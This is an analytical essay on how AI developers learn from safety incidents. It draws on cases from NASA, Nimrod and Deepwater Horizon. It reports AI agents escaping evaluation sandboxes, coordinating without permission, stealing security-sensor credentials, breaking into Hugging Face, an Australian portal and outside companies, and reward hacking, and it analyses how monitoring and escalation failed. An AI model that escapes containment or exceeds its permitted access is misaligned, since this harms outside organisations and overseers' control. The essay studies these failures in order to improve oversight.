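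OpenAI's two documents differ on how much blame this deserves. According to the summary, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but the corresponding sentence in the technical report uses "could". "Should" implies that somebody fell short of a standard, while "could" means only that an earlier response was possible, which is true of almost any accident. Both sentences refer to hindsight, which softens even "should", because a person can regret a decision that was reasonable at the time.

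Legal caution may explain the difference. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI earlier that week, and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. Whichever verb is right, OpenAI makes a more useful admission in the summary, just before the sentence with "should", where it acknowledges that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

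### Were the signals too ambiguous?

The best defence of OpenAI's staff is that these signals looked like many others that meant nothing. Models often find ways to earn a reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI reports that all current frontier models do this, mostly by harmless-looking means such as finding the answer on a public website. Some of its experiments allowed web access, so an internet connection was not suspicious in itself. A hacking evaluation is also designed to elicit hacking. The company's incident categories had no obvious place for agents cooperating without permission, which was neither an ordinary security breach nor an ordinary safety problem.

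This defence is plausible for late May. It is weaker for 27 June, when the responders had correctly identified what the agents were doing and were unsure only how much it mattered. By 5 July they had found an administrator-level compromise, which is serious under any classification.

An ambiguous alert can also justify pausing an evaluation, even when the responder is right that it is probably harmless. Suppose that a pause costs *C*, that letting a real escape continue costs *L*, and that *p* is the probability that the alert is real. If pausing would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. With invented figures of $200,000 for a pause and $100 million for an escape, the threshold is 0.2%, so the responder should pause if more than one in 500 such alerts is real.

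Telling a manager disrupts work much less than pausing a run, so the case for passing on an ambiguous warning is even stronger. But if staff send every odd result to the head of security, that person will stop reading them, and the company will have replaced one kind of structural secrecy with another. Staff need a way to decide which doubtful cases to pass on, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff apparently had to rely on their own judgement.

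OpenAI does not say in its technical report how many alerts responders traced to evaluations and cleared between May and July, or how many of those proved harmless, although it has since reviewed millions of records of what its models did in training and testing. These figures would make the defence much stronger.

### The reforms of August 2026

OpenAI announced several changes to its incident response, some already in force in August and others still in development. The changes correspond fairly well to the three failures.

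| Reform | What changes | Failure it addresses | Decision it might have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider monitoring | Software reads the reasoning of the most capable models in all training and evaluation that involves tools | Nobody notices | None before the breach: it would have revealed the activity of 8 to 13 July |
| Severity triggers | Written rules list behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents | Staff don't pass it on, or put it in the wrong category | The silence after late May and the advice of 27 June |
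| 30-minute rule | After a severe alert, responders pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Wrong category | The advice of 27 June |
| Named response teams | Security, safety and other specialists each have a defined part in the response | Staff don't pass it on | The purely technical repair of 5 and 6 July |
| Decision rights | The rules specify who may stop work and who may approve a restart | People know, but nobody is sure who should act | The restart of 7 July |

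The 30-minute rule is the most important of these because it reverses the burden of proof. In June the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which was impossible because it was true. Responders also no longer need to understand a strange new behaviour before acting on it.

However, the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so a person or system has to grade each alert first. An alert about a new kind of danger is the most likely to be graded wrongly. The severity triggers are meant to prevent such errors, but the examples OpenAI lists, such as crossing network boundaries and coordinating without permission, are mostly things that went wrong in July.

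### What happened in September

On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged an earlier episode it had not disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. Nolan (2026) reported that unnamed employees had known of the episode for weeks, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. OpenAI promised rules for disclosing such behaviour.

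This was a failure to tell the public, so it doesn't show that the news failed to reach OpenAI's leaders, but it makes the company harder to place in Westrum's scheme. Its handling of the July warnings was bureaucratic, since there is no sign that anyone punished the people who saw the message board, but what they knew wasn't passed on. Publishing a critical account of its own mistakes was closer to generative behaviour, while keeping quiet about the wiki until reporters found out was closer to pathological. Westrum's types describe whole cultures, and a company of several thousand people can treat bad news differently in its security team, its research groups and its press office.

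A second case concerned how quickly OpenAI tells the organisations its agents affect. According to Mediafax's Romanian news report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, an agent looking for figures on drug spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and informed the Australian government on 10 September. The 54 days before discovery fell under the old system, but the 30 days before notification overlapped with the new one, under which OpenAI had undertaken to clarify who decides on notifying affected parties. A month is a long time to wait before telling a government about unauthorised access to its systems, though the company may have needed time to establish the facts, and the Australian authorities said that the agent had not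 accessed anyone's personal data.

The clearest test came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no live internet access found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Mediafax, the monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent first reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer began work on it three minutes later. The total of about 18 minutes was less than OpenAI's 30-minute target for the notification alone.

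Stopping the run went much less well. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the run was expected to halt automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) called this a failure of the "kill switch" in its headline, but the human response failed too. If the alert was severe enough for an automatic stop, the 30-minute rule should also have applied, and staff took about five times that long. They may have assumed that no stop was necessary because none had happened automatically. If so, the automation made the human decision worse by leaving people unsure whether it was still theirs to make.

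Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the security upgrades made after July had proved insufficient. That is a fair judgement of containment, since the agent did get out, but OpenAI's ability to respond had improved a great deal. In July, agents had unauthorised internet access for more than 11 days before responders began to shut the evaluation down. In September it took less than three hours. The September incident was easier to deal with, because it involved one agent questioning a chatbot rather than hundreds attacking a company, but the difference is too large to dismiss. OpenAI also stopped work on its most capable models while it checked the repair, whereas in July it had restarted the evaluations within two days of taking the store offline.

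OpenAI looked further and found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by the same kind of route. The monitoring system had rated some of these less severe than the company expected. Some alerts had been misinterpreted as failed attempts to get out because the agent had not obtained the information it was looking for, even though its requests had reached systems outside the sandbox. As in June, the information was available but had been put in the wrong category, and the low severity rating meant that the 30-minute clock never started.

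## Organisations that correct errors without changing their assumptions

OpenAI's responders corrected a real fault when they closed the agents' route to the internet in July 2026, but the agents were online again within days. The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön called this kind of repair **single-loop learning** in *Organizational Learning* (1978). People correct an error within their existing assumptions. In **double-loop learning**, they also change the assumptions that produced the error. Argyris often compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that turns on the heating whenever the room falls below 68°F. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether 68°F is the right temperature.

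If a model under test gets out of its sandbox through a software store, a company that practises single-loop learning treats the open route as the error. Its engineers close the route, look for the same flaw in neighbouring services and rerun the test to check the repair. They may do all this well and still assume that a model in a sandbox is contained, and that tests therefore need less monitoring than other work.

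In double-loop learning, the engineers first ask why anyone assumed such tests were contained. They may find that they designed the sandbox for weaker models, or that they relied on a guess about the ability the test was supposed to measure. They would then assume that every sandbox will eventually leak, so they would monitor all tests and keep valuable credentials out of reach. This would give them a good chance of noticing when the next model finds a route that nobody anticipated.

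OpenAI's repair in early July was single-loop learning. Extending monitoring to evaluations in August was double-loop learning, at least about containment, because that monitoring is most useful when a sandbox fails. In September, the monitoring detected an escape through a different gap.

An organisation can also change its standards without double-loop learning. NASA repeatedly raised the amount of O-ring damage it would accept, but it kept assuming that the joint was basically sound. Not every fault needs double-loop learning, which is slow and can lead people to abandon a good assumption. A single broken component usually just needs repair, but if the same kind of failure recurs with a different cause, the underlying assumption is probably wrong.

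### What stops people from questioning an assumption

Argyris found that capable people often avoid the second loop because it would embarrass somebody. He called their habits **defensive routines**, meaning actions or policies that protect people from embarrassment or threat but also prevent them from finding out what caused it. A typical routine begins with a mixed message. For example, a research director might tell staff to raise any safety concern they have, but also tell them that the launch date is fixed. The staff conclude that concerns that would move the date are unwelcome. The director acts as if the two instructions were compatible, and nobody asks which has priority, because asking would sound like an accusation of insincerity. Even at the review after an accident, nobody can say that the question was undiscussable, because that would be the same accusation.

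Encouraging staff to speak up does little about this, since the people who need the encouragement would deny that there is a problem. They may also mean well, because much of what Argyris described is ordinary tact.

Defensive routines leave few records, so outsiders can rarely show that a company has them. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed at most. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026, said that he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but that the pace made this next to impossible. That sounds more like overwork than a taboo on discussing the problem. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI then publicly called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct", which would be surprising if nobody at the company could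 discuss it.

An organisation can also fail to learn because it is good at what it already does. Barbara Levitt and James March (1988) described a **competency trap**, in which good results with an inferior method lead people to keep practising it, so they never get enough experience with a better method to make it worth using. Suppose a safety team's usual tests catch 60% of serious faults. A new method would catch 80% after a year's practice but catches only 40% at first. If the team compares the two after a month, it will sensibly keep the old tests and never get the practice it needs to make the new method better.

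Rare disasters give organisations little to learn from, a further difficulty that March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz examined in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991). An organisation with very few accidents can study each one in more detail and from more points of view. It can also learn from near misses and imagined events. But near misses are ambiguous. A near collision between two aircraft is evidence both that collisions are likely and that pilots avoid them. OpenAI's September incident can likewise be read as proof that the sandbox still leaked or that the monitoring worked. Both are true, but one event is very little evidence of how often the monitoring will work in future.

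March and his colleagues also warned that people can settle on a shared explanation because it helps them work together, even if it is wrong. Agreement at the end of a review is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers have found the cause.

### Columbia and the reforms after Challenger

After the Challenger accident, NASA redesigned the booster joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and the joint never caused another accident. The agency also set up a new safety office at its headquarters. On 1 February 2003, 17 years after Challenger, the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas.

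The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found a history much like that of the O-rings. Under NASA's design requirements, the tank was not supposed to shed debris that could damage the shuttle, but foam came off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which the board had pictures. Engineers came to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights. In October 2002 a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster. NASA flew its next two missions, the second of them Columbia's, without having solved the problem.

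While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had to the night before Challenger's launch. It concluded that NASA's old practices, including weak concern about deviations and a silent safety programme, had returned.

NASA's single-loop learning about the joint lasted, but its attempt to change how it made decisions did not. Part of that attempt was never completed, because the programmes still funded the safety staff who were supposed to check them. The rest was gradually lost as the shuttle programme's purchasing power fell by about 40% over a decade and managers were under pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station by February 2004. NASA had to build the new joint only once, but it had to apply the new approach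 to decisions at every review for 17 years, with less money and fewer people.

The shuttle had also completed 87 flights since Challenger without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record could not exclude a loss rate of 3.4%, or about one flight in 29, but it must have felt like proof that the reforms had worked. One organisation's relapse doesn't show that all reforms fail, but it suggests when to test OpenAI's 30-minute rule on severe alerts. The rule was new in August 2026, and people still remembered the breach clearly. It would be better to judge the rule after two years of pauses that turned out to be unnecessary.

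### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had an earlier chance to question how it approved models. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

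OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, went much further and is one of the most useful accounts by any developer of a bad approval.

The fault came from a combination of changes. OpenAI trains a model partly by rating its answers and making highly rated answers more likely. The update added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Other changes made better use of memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the influence of the main rating, which had been limiting sycophancy.

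Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance.

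Expert testers also talked to the model, in what staff called "vibe checks". Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good measurements because of an impression that testers could not explain precisely. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

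Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the vibe checks. He is probably right, but OpenAI does not say how often its testers felt that a model was slightly off before a launch that went well. If they usually felt this, the feeling was weak evidence of a problem. The lack of a test for sycophancy is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the company's promises of "rigorous measurement" with its failure to measure sycophancy.

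OpenAI changed its launch rules in several ways. It said it would:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch;
- block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when the A/B results look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release;
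- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The sycophancy tests were single-loop learning, since they would catch the same fault next time. The rule about testers' judgement was double-loop, because it changed an assumption. OpenAI had assumed that good numbers outweighed an expert's unease, and it stated in writing that they would no longer automatically do so. This is a serious change in written policy. The best evidence that OpenAI follows it would be a launch that the company delayed solely because of testers' doubts.

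The episode changed what OpenAI counted as evidence before a launch, but two other assumptions survived. The first was that dangerous behaviour becomes urgent at launch. The new rules covered what OpenAI releases, but the model that broke into Hugging Face 14 months later was still unreleased. The second was that OpenAI could release a model, see what went wrong and repair it quickly. The company wrote, "Our evals won't catch everything", and promised to keep "moving quickly to fix issues".

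### Iterative deployment and David Robinson's objection

OpenAI calls this approach **iterative deployment**. It releases a series of increasingly capable models, watches how people use each one and improves the safeguards before releasing the next. The argument for it is that real use reveals problems that tests miss. In the GPT-4o episode, users showed within two days what the automated tests, the A/B test and the experts had failed to establish. OpenAI also learned how many people relied on ChatGPT for personal advice. A company that kept its models in the laboratory until it was certain they were safe might discover all such problems at once, with a much more capable model.

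Robinson argued in October 2026 that the time for this had passed. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, so he was criticising a system he had helped to build. His essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, describes colleagues who are smart, work hard and try to make good choices, so the failure it describes is organisational rather than personal.

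He argues that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that these failures grow with the models' abilities. An irreversible loss of control over an AI system would do far more harm than any single nuclear meltdown, so developers need "something much closer to perfection the first time" (quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*).

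A company can make serious failures less likely with each generation of models and still face a growing expected loss. Let *p* be the chance of a serious failure with one generation and *L* the loss if it happens, so that the expected loss is *pL*. Suppose that what the company learns multiplies *p* by *a* in the next generation, while greater capability multiplies *L* by *b*. The expected loss then changes by a factor of *ab*. If the company halves the chance of failure each time but the possible loss grows tenfold, the expected loss rises fivefold per generation. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for frontier models, and a full comparison would include the benefits of releasing them. But a falling rate of incidents does not by itself show that the expected loss is falling. And if a failure is irreversible, the company may not be able to apply what it learned to another generation.

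In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that the method worked well for chatbots but not for agents that act in the world. If so, OpenAI may be in a competency trap, because years of successful releases have made it very good at fixing problems after release but given it little practice at preventing them.

He wants developers to copy the redundancy of airports and nuclear plants, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster because other checks will catch the mistake. He also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. The newsletter writer Zvi quotes him as saying that, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI could refute this by naming such people, which makes it the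 easiest part of the essay to check, and much easier than what the essay says about "culture".

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can "safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* also reports that the company is working more with outside evaluators and expanding real-time monitoring. OpenAI had paused training and held back a model that autumn, which partly supports its reply. But it did so after failures, which is the pattern Robinson objects to.

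The dispute that followed, which Zvi reproduces, was partly about what iterative deployment means. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted having helped to spread the idea. He still thinks companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way, but he objects to releasing products with known flaws when this speeds up shipping but teaches nobody anything. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" answered that the approach had been "a massive success", and that if it is now too dangerous to continue, people found that out through iterative deployment.

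Brundage's distinction is the most useful part of this exchange. OpenAI learned some things from the GPT-4o release that it could have learned only through real use, such as how much people relied on the model. But the company already knew about the risk of sycophancy and could have tested for it. Roon's answer is fair about the past, but it doesn't give a reason to continue once the danger is known. The July breach also happened during testing, without any public release. OpenAI was still learning by trial and error, but it had no users to notice the problem, and Hugging Face suffered the harm.

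The best objection to Robinson is that aviation and nuclear power also became safe through trial and error. Tom's Hardware notes that their lessons came from disasters that killed thousands of people. AI developers can borrow those lessons for access controls, staffing and emergency procedures, but no other industry knows how to make a model behave well when unobserved. Robinson accepts this and told The Ezra Klein Show that alignment, the attempt to make models act as people intend, is a scientific problem because "we don't know how". Zvi agrees with him about OpenAI's culture but thinks even the culture he wants would be inadequate for systems more capable than people.

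If companies can't wait to learn from real disasters, they have to learn from imagined ones. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that greater severity and shorter response times make learning by doing "undesirable or infeasible", and that developers' policies mostly assume prevention will succeed. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to specified emergencies. Officials could then find gaps and incompatible plans before a crisis. The registry would help with scenarios somebody has thought of, but it might not have included one like the agents' message board.

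### Can good organisation prevent disasters?

Robinson's examples are part of an argument sociologists have had since the 1980s. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, which all did dangerous, complicated work with remarkably few serious accidents. The researchers called them **high-reliability organisations** and tried to explain their success. On a carrier, several people watch the same landing and anyone who sees a danger can stop it. Under pressure, the crew sets aside the ordinary hierarchy so that a junior sailor who understands the problem can make the decision.

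Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later reduced the theory to five habits in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). People in these organisations pay close attention to small failures, distrust simple explanations, follow the work as it happens, prepare to recover from errors and let whoever knows most decide.

Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after he studied Three Mile Island, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is **interactive complexity**, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. The second is **tight coupling**, meaning that one event leads to another too quickly for people to intervene. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. Complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while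 tight coupling requires strict central control, and Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds another part that can interact with the rest. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses in military records, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to favour high reliability theory. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

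Some of the dangers came from safety measures. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near an American radar base in Greenland. It was there so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack on the base from a communications failure. If it had hit the base and a weapon had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that military units often played down near misses to avoid blame, which kept others from learning about them.

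Sagan thought that Perrow's theory explained this record better. A supporter of high reliability can answer that people caught all of these errors before they led to war. Near misses can be read either way, and both theories are hard to refute. Perrow can say that an organisation without accidents has been lucky so far, and his opponents can say that an organisation that has an accident was not highly reliable. Sagan's evidence shows that a long record without a disaster can hide frequent close calls, so a developer would need to count its close calls to know which theory its own experience supports.

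AI developers lack several conditions that the Berkeley researchers found in the organisations they studied. Operators of reactors and carriers know their machines well and change them slowly, whereas frontier developers train a new system every few months and can't fully explain how the last one works. Carrier crews repeat the same dangerous operations thousands of times and drill constantly, but a developer may face a particular kind of escape only once. Air traffic controllers can delay flights without arguing that safety matters more than punctuality. At OpenAI, by Robinson's account, staff sprint from one launch to the next.

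Robinson also wrote that three and a half years made him one of the company's longest-serving employees. Aircraft carriers constantly replace their crews too, so high turnover doesn't rule out reliability. But the Navy compensates with standard training and experienced petty officers, and a company that has grown as fast as OpenAI has had little time to develop either. OpenAI's managers also didn't let the people who knew most decide on GPT-4o, although the rules they wrote afterwards would allow it.

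Some of these conditions could change, but probably not quickly. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, a 2023 forum post that urged AI companies to adopt high-reliability methods, describes an American hospital group that reported far fewer serious safety events after eight years of working on its management and culture. The post expresses some doubt about the figures. It also points out that hospitals have an easier task, because everyone can see when a patient dies and nobody wants it to happen. Employees who don't believe in a risk will look for ways around the rules, so an AI company would have to persuade its staff as well as write procedures.

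The July breach had both of Perrow's properties. The message board was the kind of unplanned interaction he described, and the agents acted faster than the staff who were trying to stop them. The agents also obtained credentials for the security tool's sensors, so a safety device had become another target. But developers have some control over both properties. They can separate their test networks, limit how many agents run at once and make each agent wait for approval before it acts outside its container. These measures would slow research, and none is certain to work.

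High-reliability methods are worth adopting for failures a company can recover from, even if Perrow is right that some accidents are inevitable, because they can still make accidents less frequent. Planning as if he is right is safer when the risk is a loss of control that nobody could reverse. This will delay a useful system if he is wrong, but a developer that wrongly believes it has become highly reliable may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

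## Tests that reassure without informing

A developer has to find out what is wrong with its models before they cause a disaster. It does this mainly through evaluations, but a dangerous model may pass an evaluation that could not have exposed the danger.

The **probative value** of a test result is how much it should change our belief that a system is safe. For a pass, it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a safe system would pass divided by the probability that an unsafe one would. If both are equally likely to pass, the ratio is 1 and the pass is no evidence of safety, however much work went into the test.

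### What a pass is worth

Suppose that reviewers put the chance that a new model is unsafe at 10%, and that 98% of safe models pass a certain test. Let *u* be the proportion of unsafe models that also pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is unsafe once it has passed is

0.10*u* / (0.10*u* + 0.90 × 0.98).

The table compares a weak test, which 90% of unsafe models pass, with a strong one, which only 20% pass.

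| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models that pass (*u*) | 90% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.09 | 4.9 |
| Risk after a pass | 9.3% | 2.2% |
| Risk after a failure | 36% | 82% |

Safe models do equally well on both tests, so a company that had tested only safe models couldn't tell which kind of test it had. It would need to know *u*, which is hard to measure because developers have few models they know to be dangerous.

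The weak test is still worth running because a failure would raise the risk to 36%, but it is a mistake to find its passes reassuring. One pass on the strong test is as much evidence of safety as 19 passes on independent weak tests, and real tests are rarely independent. If the tests all miss the same behaviour, an unsafe model that passes one will pass the rest.

Rerunning a strong test until the model passes can also make it about as useful as a weak one. An unsafe model with a 20% chance of passing each independent attempt has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

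### Probative blindness

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, the safety researchers Rae and Alexander (2017) say that safety work suffers from **probative blindness** when it gives people confidence in safety "disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". They look for a specific piece of work that people expected to yield new information about safety but that did not change what the organisation believed. This excludes tests that nobody ran and warnings that managers understood but failed to act on.

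The requirement that belief doesn't change fits awkwardly with the definition, since growing confidence is a change of belief. Rae and Alexander don't use probabilities, but the likelihood ratio makes the idea clearer. Safety work is blind if it would have produced much the same results for a dangerous system.

One of their examples is the battery of the Boeing 787. In November 2006 its maker, GS Yuasa, drove a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded that a short in one cell would not spread to the others. The company had tested a development version below the battery's maximum operating temperature. Thales, which designed the battery system, relied on GS Yuasa's conclusion, Boeing relied on Thales, and the American aviation regulator approved the result. Four organisations seemed to agree, but most of their confidence came from that one test. Boeing estimated the chance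 of a cell venting smoke at below one in ten billion flight hours, but two batteries failed within the first 52,000 hours.

GS Yuasa also scanned every finished battery for stray debris and wrinkles inside the cells, but the scan's resolution was too low to show either, so a battery with these defects was as likely to pass as one without them.

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had a better test in 2010. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to find out whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back oil and gas. The pressure rose, which meant the cement was not holding. The crew attributed the reading to a "bladder effect", which was not a recognised phenomenon, then repeated the test on a different pipe and accepted that result. The well blew out that day, killing 11 people.

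Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that make such blindness likely:

- people already believe strongly that the system is safe;
- they care more about compliance than about risk;
- they count the work as successful if it finds no problems;
- managers want certainty;
- the staff lack the necessary skills;
- safety staff work apart from designers and operators;
- it would be hard to do anything about a problem.

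They present these as hypotheses because they drew them, with hindsight, from four well-documented disasters. They also think most organisations doing dangerous work probably have some of these conditions, so finding one at an AI developer is a reason to examine its tests but doesn't prove that the tests can't detect problems.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The year before, Britain's Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case arguing that the Nimrod was acceptably safe. BAE Systems and a ministry team wrote it, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

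*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a government-commissioned inquiry, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case missed serious fire risks that a duct and a modification for in-flight refuelling had posed for years. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a competent safety case would have found these faults and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

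Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a "tick-box" exercise. Rae and Alexander add that the project was meant from the outset to support "the high level of corporate confidence" in the aircraft. Given that purpose, the people who wrote the safety case would probably have reached the same conclusion whether or not the Nimrod was dangerous.

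Haddon-Cave also blamed incompetence and cynicism, so the failure was only partly organisational, in the sense of procedures letting down good people. But a careful author with the same brief would still have looked for evidence of safety. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to make authors look for danger. His statement *Nimrod Review* (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, but the ministry later rejected risk cases.

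### Safety cases for AI

AI developers are now adopting the same method. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain that a safety case needs an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the arguments hold. In their example, the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million.

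The reader of a safety case is supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, which puts the burden of proof where NASA's reviews originally put it. The developer also has to explain why a model below the capability thresholds in its frontier safety framework is safe, not just show that it is below them. That explanation could expose a danger that the framework left out. Both requirements are advantages, but a precise target doesn't mean that anyone can measure the risk, as Boeing's figure of one in ten billion shows.

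Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases provide false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but Haddon-Cave found the same confidence among the people who produced the Nimrod safety case.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have adapted the safety case. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Most AI versions justify a finished model at the point of release, often on the grounds that the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of the decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only part of that work. Feakins and colleagues warn that AI safety cases could become "paper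 safety", documents that rubber-stamp a decision. The Nimrod safety case was an example, since it was written to justify an aircraft already in service.

OpenAI's proposal partly answers this criticism, because it applies during training and not only at release. However, a company halfway through an expensive run has a strong reason to find the safety case convincing. One written before the run starts would be easier to reject. The comparison with engines is also limited. Engineers know which design decisions make an engine reliable, but nobody knows which training decisions reliably make a model safe, so AI developers have to depend more on tests, at least for now.

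The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a more basic objection, which Feakins and colleagues discuss. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because building a case for safety harms their reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That is true of a good safety case, but its authors must be prepared to find danger, and the format can't guarantee that they are.

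### Anthropic's cyber evaluations

A developer's evaluations rest on assumptions that the tests don't check, whether or not the developer writes a safety case. Evaluators usually assume that the test environment is isolated, that they have drawn out the model's full ability, that the model behaves the same when it detects signs of a test, and that the categories they test for cover the danger. Events in 2026 cast doubt on all four assumptions.

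After OpenAI disclosed its breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which staff also believed. But the machines were online, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that built the exercises. Neither company knew this until late July.

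Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped once it identified the target as real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

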